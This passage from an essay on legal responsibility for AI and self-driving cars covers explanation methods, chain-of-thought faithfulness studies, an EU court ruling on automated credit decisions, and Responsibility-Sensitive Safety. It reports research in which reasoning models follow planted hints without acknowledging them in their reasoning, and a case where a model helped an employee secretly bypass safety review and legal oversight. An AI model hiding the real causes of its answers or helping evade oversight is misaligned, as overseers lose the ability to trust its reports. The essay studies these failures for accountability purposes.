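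The jury's percentages of fault could also limit punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded, so the request only makes sense if it refers to Tesla's 33% share. That would limit the punitive damages to about $128 million. Each percentage point of fault that a jury assigned to an inattentive driver would then lower the maximum punitive damages against the manufacturer.

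## Whether the reasons an AI system gives are the real ones

In Tempe, investigators could explain the rules that Uber's engineers had written, but not fully why the software labelled Herzberg as it did. In many AI systems, the whole decision process is that hard to explain. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a vast number of numerical settings learned in training, and nobody can find the reason for an output just by reading them. The explanation has to come from a separate method or from the system itself, and either can be wrong.

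There are four main kinds:

- Attribution scores divide an output among the inputs. SHAP does this with the Shapley value, treating each input as one of the parties. LIME makes many small changes to the input, records how the system responds, and fits a simple formula to the results.
- A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output.
- A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts.
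- Interpretability tools read the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes an input, and translate them into something people can understand.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's software approves a loan only if the applicant's income exceeds her debt by at least $30,000. The software refuses an applicant with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $20,000, because the difference is only $20,000.

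SHAP explains her score by comparing her with a reference person, and someone has to choose that person.

| Reference person | Their score | Gap to explain | Due to income | Due to debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 10 | 40 (approved) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Income 45, debt 20 | 25 (refused) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Income 50, debt 20 | 30 (approved) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Income and debt matter equally when the applicant is compared with the first person. When the applicant is compared with the second, income accounts for the whole difference in score. But the bank would have refused the second person too, so that comparison only explains why the applicant scored lower than another rejected applicant. The third person would have narrowly qualified for the loan, and that comparison also attributes the whole difference to income. All three calculations are correct. In practice, SHAP usually averages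 over many reference people, which makes the choice of reference less visible but does not remove it.

LIME involves a similar choice, the size of the region around the input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes SHAP and LIME as building a simple model that predicts how the complex one behaves in that region. If LIME varies income and debt by at most 4 each, the best variant scores 44 − 16 = 28, and the software refuses every variant. LIME would then attribute no effect on the decision to income or debt, but with a wider region it would attribute an effect to both.

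A counterfactual explanation might be that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of 50. A debt of 10 would also have been enough, as would an income of 45 with a debt of 15. Such explanations apply the but-for test to the inputs, and they are probably the most useful kind for her. She can learn from them what to change and, if the bank has recorded her income wrongly, whether the mistake mattered. But the bank still decides which of the many true counterfactuals to give her.

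She can't learn from any of these explanations who set the threshold at 30, or whether that person had any evidence for it. With a threshold of 20 she would have got the loan, so the choice of 30 was a but-for cause of the refusal. But a method that divides the result among the inputs will never attribute any of it to the threshold, because the threshold is part of the software and not an input.

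### Planting a reason and looking for it

We can check the explanations of the loan because we know the rule, but nobody knows the rule a language model follows. Researchers therefore give the model a reason to change its answer and check whether that reason appears in its chain of thought. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint was probably the cause, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

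Researchers at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint to questions from two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long, detailed account isn't necessarily true. When further training taught the models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

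Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had given a certain answer in an earlier conversation, and another offered an answer obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. The hints changed the answer 10,276 times. On average, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not clearly higher for larger models than for small ones.

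These rates are much higher than Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes this partly to more explicit hints, and possibly to an updated version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Young's own data show that the definition matters a lot. Young judged the same responses with two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for keywords first and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

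| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The judging method also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models when Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge, with 68.3%, and first under the other method, with 98.9%. In a lawsuit, each side could hire an expert who used the method that favored its case.

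Young also used a cruder keyword search to compare the chain of thought with the final answer that users see. Roughly 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Anyone who keeps only the final answers loses much of the evidence.

### Newer models and less obvious influences

The problem persists in newer models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions each could usually answer correctly without help. The text around the question contained a simple hint, which was a wrong answer. All eleven models followed the hint more often than chance would explain, and many often did so without mentioning it. GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint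 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when there was no hint. For two other models the difference was only 3 points.

When the models had to do a calculation to find the hint, most of them rarely followed it without acknowledging it. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed such hints often, but almost always acknowledged them. This is encouraging for accident investigators, because a harmful act that takes a lot of reasoning may be more likely to leave a trace. But Dhoot and colleagues warn that models differ in how much reasoning they need, so a result for one does not carry over to another.

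In most of these tests, the hint is in the question itself. Software agents also get information from emails, documents and web pages they retrieve with tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them clues about a user's views, for example before a question about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The clue was either in the user's message or in a tool's output. It was either a summary of the user's views or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

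They then checked whether the chain of thought behind answers that matched the user's views recorded a decision to tailor the answer. This is a stricter test than looking for a mention of the clue. In all 15 models, such a record was less common when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and it was also less common when the model had to infer the user's views. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between the user's message and the tool in only seven models.

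For assigning responsibility, this is a more serious failure than ignoring a professor's opinion in a quiz. Suppose a supplier sends a misleading document that leads an agent to make a harmful purchase. The chain of thought may present the purchase as the agent's own idea, which leaves the supplier out of the answer to the first of the five questions, who did what.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about their models and found that none of them reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. A single test is not enough, because chains of thought can be unfaithful in different ways. A model may settle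 on an answer and then write a justification for it, or it may need to write text to reach the answer even though the words don't describe its computation. Researchers can detect the first problem with planted hints, but to detect the second they have to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes.

### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiments make chains of thought look worse than they are, because an explanation that leaves out a hint may only be incomplete. Any short text about a computation spread across a whole network has to omit something, and what remains can still be true.

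They collected chains of thought that had failed the hint test and applied other tests to them. Replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so the text had influenced some of the answers. They also drew many responses to the same question. With the professor hint, Google's small Gemma 3 model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. That suggests single responses often leave out something the model could have included. But when the hint was in metadata or a visual marking, extra attempts made little difference.

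Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not prove the rest of the text false. Their defence is less helpful after an accident, because the system produced only one chain of thought at the moment of the harm. Knowing that it would have mentioned the decisive factor in one of 15 other attempts does little for an injured person. An incomplete explanation can also mislead about responsibility as badly as a false one if it omits a factor that a particular person supplied.

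Mayne and colleagues make a more positive case. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, first without the original model's explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

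(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Scores across the 18 models ranged from 11% to about 37%. The conclusion also held when the observers got chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. A model's own explanation was more helpful than one by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. So asking the system itself seems to have some benefit.

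However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of taking no active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the principle it had given did not decide its choice. A court that heard only the first answer could not have known this.

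Mayne and colleagues also criticise the hint experiments for relying on failures that will disappear as models improve. Evidence from GPT-5.5 suggests that these failures have not disappeared yet. The two kinds of test are also compatible, because an explanation can be informative on average and still be wrong in the case that a court has to decide.

### Looking inside, or running it again

Interpretability tools could avoid the problem because they don't rely on the model's own account. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three of them on odd behaviour that arose naturally. An AI agent read a transcript of a model's behaviour and estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed that behaviour. When given one of the tools, the agent could also examine the model's activations before answering.

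None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two models under study and with agents from three companies. The tools have helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide some unusual behaviour. In this case, their output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely identified the first as the cause of the second. One tool's output did so in only 0.6% of the cases where this was true.

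Running the model again with a different prompt did work, and this is how Karvonen and colleagues found the right answers in the first place. For example, the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled it.

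In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass safety review and legal oversight. The experiments traced this to a line telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. This finding is much more useful for assigning responsibility than a list of activations, because a person or a company usually writes the system prompt, and we can then ask what they could have known about the line's effects.

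An investigation of this kind costs only about one or two dollars, but access may be an obstacle. The other side in a dispute needs the same version of the model and a complete copy of its input, and the developer may control both. The result is also a probability, while a court applying the but-for test has to decide whether the code error would have happened with different names. The best available answer is that the error's frequency would have fallen from 87% to 3%. That's convincing enough here, but a court would find it much harder to decide if the fall were from 60% to 40%.

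### Giving reasons to the person who decides

The explanations discussed so far help an investigator after the event. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want the explanation to come before the decision, so that a human can use it to decide and can fairly bear responsibility for the result.

In their example, a personnel manager called Herbert has to fill a management position, and April, a Black woman, applies. If Herbert rejects her because of her race and gender, he is to blame. But an automated system might rank her last for the same reasons, perhaps indirectly, through her postcode or hobbies. If nobody could have foreseen this, there may be a responsibility gap.

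Baum and colleagues argue for closing the gap by having a person make the final decision. If only the developer were responsible, the many companies that use the software would have little reason to be careful with it. But people are responsible only for what they are in a position to know. If Herbert sees only a ranking, he may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, because he doesn't know he is doing so. He therefore needs an explanation of the ranking, and Baum and colleagues think the best kind gives him reasons he can weigh against his own.

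The advantage of having a system's reasons is clearest when the human disagrees with it. Suppose Herbert thinks April is the best candidate and the system ranks her last. Without reasons, he can only guess which of them has missed something. If the system's reason is a two-year gap in her employment, and Herbert knows she spent those years caring for a sick parent, he can overrule the system and explain why.

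This is a good argument for hiring and lending, where there is time to read an explanation, but it is little help when a car has one second to brake. Baum and colleagues accept that responsibility is hard to secure for fully autonomous systems, so they want to keep a human involved.

More seriously, the argument depends on the system's explanations being faithful. April's postcode might have decided her ranking while the system gave a lack of management experience as the reason. If Herbert finds that reason plausible and rejects her, he still doesn't know that he is discriminating, so by Baum and colleagues' own condition he is not responsible for it. The responsibility gap remains and is harder to find, because April's file now contains a plausible reason and the name of a manager who accepted it.

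Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, accept that responsible use of these algorithms requires explanations, but worry about how the public will react to the explanations. People blame agents for the reasons they act on. A system that offers reasons for its decisions may therefore look like an agent that deserves blame. This confusion would benefit the company that built the system, since the system itself cannot pay compensation or serve a sentence.

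Explanations could also shift blame to the user. If April sues, Herbert's employer can point out that he had the system's reasons on his screen and approved the result. He may have had two minutes for each application and no power to change the software, which would make him a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone. The person affected by the decision can attract blame too. Telling the loan applicant that she would have got the loan with a smaller debt makes the refusal look like her own doing, when it also depended on a threshold the bank chose. These are predictions about how people judge, and experiments with human participants would be needed to measure how strong the effects are.

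### What the EU's highest court requires

A customer known as CK applied for a mobile phone contract in Austria that would have cost €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her, among other things, that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

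The explanation therefore contradicted the decision it was meant to explain. In her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives a person subject to a significant, purely automated decision a genuine right to an explanation. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, which in effect means it must be faithful.

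The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In the loan example, the bank could probably comply by telling the applicant that it subtracts debt from income, that it requires a result of at least 30, and that another 10 of income would have been enough.

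Meeting both requirements is much harder with a large neural network. A short explanation has to omit most of what happened, and research on language models suggests that the omissions can include the decisive factor. The company may not know whether its explanation is faithful, and the customer is even less able to find out. An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that CK also receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after her own, so that she could check for consistency. Dun & Bradstreet objected that its methods were a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Member states may not adopt a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

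According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU held in an earlier ruling, from 2023, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score. The ruling deals with a version of the problem of many hands, since a credit agency could otherwise argue that it only calculates the score and that the phone company makes the decision.

| Question | What CK learned from the agency | What the ruling entitles her to |
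|---|---|---|
| Who did what? | The agency's score, and that it gave some data equal weight | Which of her data the agency used, and how |
| Would the outcome have differed? | Nothing useful | Possibly, how far different data would have changed the result |
| What could each party have known? | Nothing | Nothing about what the agency knew of its system's errors |
| What duty did each have? | The agency denied that it had to disclose more | A clear duty to explain, with limits that a regulator or court sets |
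| Can an opposing party trust the record? | No, because it contradicted the decision | A regulator or court can inspect material that the agency calls secret |

The blank in the third row reflects the right's purpose, which is to let people understand and contest a decision. The court did not design it to establish who was at fault in building the system, and it would be of little use to a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

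In October 2019, an Austrian court held Dun & Bradstreet responsible, but only for failing to explain itself. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, then rejected CK's request on the ground that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the 2019 decision, and left the Austrian court to decide what the company had to hand over.

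## A formal rule for blame between cars: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Explanations of the kind CK asked for come after the decision. Engineers can also define careful behaviour in advance, prove that it prevents harm, and afterwards blame whoever departed from it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed the best-known attempt to do this for self-driving cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

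All three worked at Mobileye, which sells driving technology to carmakers, and Amnon Shashua was its chief executive. Such a company would like to know in advance when its cars will not be to blame. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the theory, Hasuo (2022) says that the vague boundary of responsibility exposes manufacturers to unexpected liabilities and could keep them out of the business. This commercial interest matters when someone chooses the numbers used in the rule, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

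### Five rules and a theorem

Nobody can promise that a self-driving car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a busy highway can do nothing if another car steers into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also think that test driving cannot show whether a car is safe enough. They put the risk of a fatal accident at about one per million hours of human driving and want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

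Their aim is therefore a car that never *causes* a crash. RSS turns the legal duty of care into mathematics, starting from five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The formal version defines a safe distance lengthwise and another sideways. A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close in both directions at once. Each car must then make a "proper response". A car that has come too close to the one ahead must keep its acceleration within a set limit during a short response time, then brake at a set minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again. The car ahead only has to avoid braking harder than a set maximum. After a crash, a car is responsible if it failed to make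 its proper response.

The main theorem is that no collisions can occur if every road user complies. The proof considers each pair of cars separately. Two cars can collide only after their situation becomes dangerous, so the proof starts from the last moment at which it was safe. If both cars respond properly from then on, they either return to safety or stop closing in on each other, without touching. The same argument applies each time their situation becomes dangerous again.

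Applying the rule to two cars at a time keeps the calculation manageable, but it also affects which duties each car has. Suppose the rule required a car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind. A car in a queue might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the duty to speed up out of the basic response because resolving such conflicts would need heavier computation and a different proof. That is a good engineering reason, but it has little to do with what drivers owe each other.

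### The safe following distance

For two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, the minimum safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst: the rear car accelerates at the maximum rate a until it responds, then brakes at only b_min, the least braking the rule allows, while the front car brakes at b_max, the most the rear car has to expect.

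Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

| Term | What it measures | Metres if b_min = 4 | Metres if b_min = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | Distance the rear car covers at its present speed before it responds | 10 | 10 |
| ½·a·ρ² | Extra distance if it is accelerating at the time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) | Its braking distance, from 21 m/s | 55.1 | 36.75 |
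| v_f²/(2·b_max) | The front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts | −25 | −25 |
| d | Minimum safe gap | 40.4 | 22 |

Now suppose the rear car has been following steadily at 30 m when the front car hits a stalled truck and stops within 10 m. The rear car responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 43.3 m to stop and has only 40 m, so it hits the front car at about 14 mph.

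The same crash log gives opposite verdicts depending on the value the rule sets for b_min. If b_min is 6, the rear car is blameless because its gap was safe, it responded properly, and the front car stopped faster than the rule allows. If b_min is 4, the rear car is at fault because its gap was too short all along and it should already have been braking to widen it. With a gap of 40.4 m, it would have stopped about 7 m short of the front car.

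### Who sets the numbers, and who answers for them

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. They could differ between robots and humans, and between dry and icy roads. Hasuo says the values depend on traffic laws, regional customs and the vehicle's specifications, and cites an example with a response time of 0.3 seconds. Changing only the response time to that figure would cut the 40.4 m gap to 34.1 m.

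No parameter setting is purely technical. To be safe whatever the front car does, the rear car would have to treat it as already stationary, which requires a gap of 65.4 m when b_min is 4. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. Hasuo's version of the proof excludes freak events, such as a comet stopping the car ahead, since nobody would hold the following driver responsible. This is easy to accept for comets, but crashes stop cars much more often. Whether a follower should allow for crashes depends on how much risk the public will accept in return for shorter queues.

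If a regulator chooses 6 and people die in crashes that 4 would have prevented, the manufacturer can say that it obeyed the rule, and suing the regulator may be difficult. If the manufacturer chooses, a court can ask what it knew about crashes at that distance. RSS cannot help in either case because it is a test of how cars behave under given settings, just as the explanations of the refused loan were based on the bank's existing threshold. Yet in the example, the choice of 6 over 4 was a but-for cause of the crash, provided the car would have kept whatever gap the rule required.

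### Where the guarantee runs out

RSS assumes that a car correctly detects where everything is. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car whose sensors miss the vehicle ahead is not guaranteed to follow even the first rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that sensing mistakes, software bugs and hardware failures can still make a car cause a crash, and they aim for less than one such crash per billion hours.

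They propose three redundant sensing systems that use different technologies. Each judges whether a situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. If each system's probability of missing a danger and its probability of raising a false alarm are both at most p, the majority's probability of making either mistake is at most 6·c·p². Here c measures how much the systems tend to fail together, and is 1 if their errors are unrelated. With p at 1 in 100,000 and c at 1, the bound is 0.6 in a billion. Developers could then test each system on roughly 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion.

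The weak point is c, because fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the errors differ, since in such weather cameras tend to miss objects while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. That is plausible, but if c were 1,000, the bound would be 600 times the target. Measuring c directly means waiting for two systems to fail at once, which could take about as much driving as the method is supposed to save.

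Under RSS, a car that fails to respond is responsible whatever the reason, even if it did not detect the object. But its own log may show perfect compliance towards everything it did detect, so an opposing party would need independent evidence, such as data from the separate recorders in the Tempe car. RSS also assigns responsibility only to the car, and does not determine whether the camera supplier, the programmer or the owner should pay.

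Slippery roads cause a similar problem. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s² while the front car, on dry road, can brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap grows from 40.4 m to 95.5 m. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that variable and uncertain conditions make it hard to ensure safety without driving too cautiously. Separate settings for ice and snow help only if the car recognises the surface in time, so the guarantee again depends on perception.

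RSS covers pedestrians, but some of its assumptions about them are open to dispute. Under RSS, a car may keep its normal speed as it passes a pedestrian waiting at a red light, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. RSS also allows the car to drive as if no child hidden behind a parked car will dart into its path. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that without such assumptions, a car would have to treat every hidden spot as a threat and could hardly move. Many parents, and probably some judges, would still say that a driver on a street full of parked cars should expect a child to dart out.

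Under the theorem, a crash can happen only if somebody broke the rules. Hasuo, who compares the rules to a contract between road users, concludes that whoever broke them is liable. That does not follow, for two reasons. First, the breach may not have caused the collision. If the front car in the example had stopped dead, the rear car would have hit it even from 40.4 m, though at about 13 mph instead of 28. A negligence claim requires harm that the breach caused, and here the breach only made the harm worse.

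The other reason is that the rule-breaker may not be involved in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that follows another at a safe distance on a highway. The leading car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The follower cannot swerve because there is a car beside it, and it crashes into the stationary vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the leading car would keep a safe distance from anything in front, but the leading car, which failed to do so, hit nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that nobody is clearly responsible, so a rule meant to make blame precise leaves a responsibility gap. The but-for test does better here, since the crash would not have happened if the leading car had kept its distance.

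The fifth rule covers a car that keeps to its basic duties but could still prevent a crash. If another car fails to respond properly and a "legal evasive manoeuvre" exists, the first car must take it. A manoeuvre qualifies only if it avoids the collision completely, ends the danger and respects the car's basic duties to everyone else nearby. So a car that could have turned a fatal crash into a minor one by swerving has no extra duty to do so. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar all-or-nothing condition for hard braking, and it is hard to see why a court should accept such a condition as reasonable care.

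| Question | What RSS contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what? | Which car failed to respond properly, and when | Which person or company was behind the failure |
| Would the outcome have differed? | Compliance by everyone would have prevented the crash | Whether this particular breach made the difference |
| What could each party have known? | What a car may assume about others and about hidden places | What the maker knew about its sensors and settings |
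| What duty did each have? | An exact duty for every car | Whether that duty amounts to reasonable care |
| Can an opposing party trust the record? | Anyone can repeat the calculation | The positions and speeds may come only from the maker's sensors |

### From proposal to industry standard

*Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) described RSS as a catalyst for discussion among carmakers, industry groups and regulators. Much of that discussion moved to the engineering association IEEE, which published its standard 2846 in 2022. The standard defines a minimum set of assumptions that designers of a safety model must consider about what other road users might reasonably do, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. It is separate from RSS, and a white paper from IEEE (2023) shows how several safety models can use it.

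A companion document, IEEE 3321, describes ways to find suitable values or ranges for the assumptions. This leaves much of the choice between 4 and 6 to whoever applies it. IEEE also warns on the working group's page that following the document does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

The group's membership matters because its assumptions could be used as evidence of what a careful company does. Jack Weast of Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, chaired it for over two years, according to IEEE (2022). He had helped write a revision of the RSS paper. Francesca Favaro of Waymo succeeded him. The status report from IEEE (2026) lists eight voting members: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. Mobileye has no vote, so the company that proposed RSS no longer controls the standard. But all the voting members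 are companies with a stake in automated driving, and none represents pedestrians or crash victims. A May 2026 amendment added more scenarios and road users.

Researchers still commonly use RSS as a reference point. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenarios, calls RSS widely adopted but notes that its distances are intentionally conservative. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applies the following-distance rule to urban air traffic and adds that the rule's effect on traffic flow is not guaranteed.

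Mobileye's *Driverless MaaS* page still listed RSS among the company's technologies in the summer of 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that Mobileye will compete with the carmakers it supplies, and CTech puts the planned initial fleet at about 100 vehicles. The service will increase Mobileye's own exposure, because a company that runs its own taxis cannot argue, as a supplier can, that the carmaker approved the settings.

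Mobileye also uses audits. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the testing company TÜV SÜD certified that Mobileye's process for developing automatic emergency braking complies with ISO 21448, an international safety standard. This audit is evidence of how carefully the company works, which the theorem does not address. Neither the audit nor the theorem can establish that a particular car kept its distance on a particular day.

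### Letting a computer check the proof

The 2017 proofs were done on paper, where mistakes are easy to miss. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) redid part of the work in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining computer decisions with continuous motion. They confirmed that the distances are safe for two cars in one lane, whether they travel in the same direction or towards each other. They also proved that the distances are the smallest possible, since with any shorter gap some permitted behaviour ends in a collision.

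Their method can also help after a crash. From the proved model they derived a monitor, a formula that compares what a car does with what the model allows. In one simulation they gave the rear car a faulty controller. The monitor raised an alarm when the car kept accelerating one step too long, and a proper response at that moment would still have prevented the collision. An investigator with such a record would know when the breach occurred and whether correcting it would have changed the outcome, information that juries usually lack.

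Strauss and Mitsch acknowledge that they did not prove the sideways rules, which need a different argument, and that they left tyre friction out of their model because it would make the equations of motion much harder to handle. Their proof holds for any values of ρ, a, b_min and b_max within broad limits, so somebody still has to choose them.

*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the proofs to control strategies at intersections. Hasuo recommends verifying only two simple programs, because the car's main software may be far too complex to verify. One program, the supervisor, monitors the safe distance and, when the car is about to violate it, hands control to the other, which makes the proper response. This is probably the most practical use of RSS, though the supervisor still relies on the car's sensors.

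### Proofs about neural networks

Some systems have no simple part that can take over, so the proof must be about the neural network itself. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had made a table of the right manoeuvre for each situation, but *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) explains that the table was too large to store on board. Engineers compressed it into 45 neural networks. Each has only 300 neurons, takes five inputs and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a turn or no manoeuvre.

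Researchers wrote ten safety properties for these networks. One is that the network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property for every input in a given range, which no amount of testing can do. The results were good, but verification could be slow. *NNV* (2020) compares eight methods on one network and one property. The fastest successful method took about one second and the slowest over two hours, while three quick approximate methods returned "unknown". *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports that an exact method ran out of time on three networks for one property.

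These proofs concern only advice, and proving that the network never gives one kind of bad advice is much weaker than proving that two aircraft will not collide. The properties do not cover a pilot who ignores the advice or a sensor that misjudges the other aircraft's speed, and they do not show that the original table was right.

Even the narrower guarantees can fail, because many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the result can depend slightly on the order of the calculations. If a network's two highest scores are almost equal, rounding can change which one is higher, and the network can then produce an output that the verifier had ruled out.

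Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this happens in practice. They found inputs that broke a verifier's guarantee that small changes to an input would not change the network's answer, a property called robustness. They also built networks that made another verifier give wrong results. Their examples did not involve ACAS Xu, but *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) notes that the verifiers for ACAS Xu are vulnerable to the same kind of error. It proposes rounding the inputs to a limited set of values and then running the network on every one of them, with the same software the aircraft would use. This removes the problem, but it is feasible only because the network has five inputs, whereas a camera image has millions.

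Research on the general problem continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Strauss and Mitsch also ignore rounding when they translate their proved model into ordinary code, although they name a known way to deal with it. The date of Jia and Rinard's paper may matter as much as its content for assigning responsibility. A developer who relied on such a verifier in 2018 could reasonably say that nobody had warned of the danger, but that excuse is much weaker for a developer who did so in 2026.

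### When proofs become cheap

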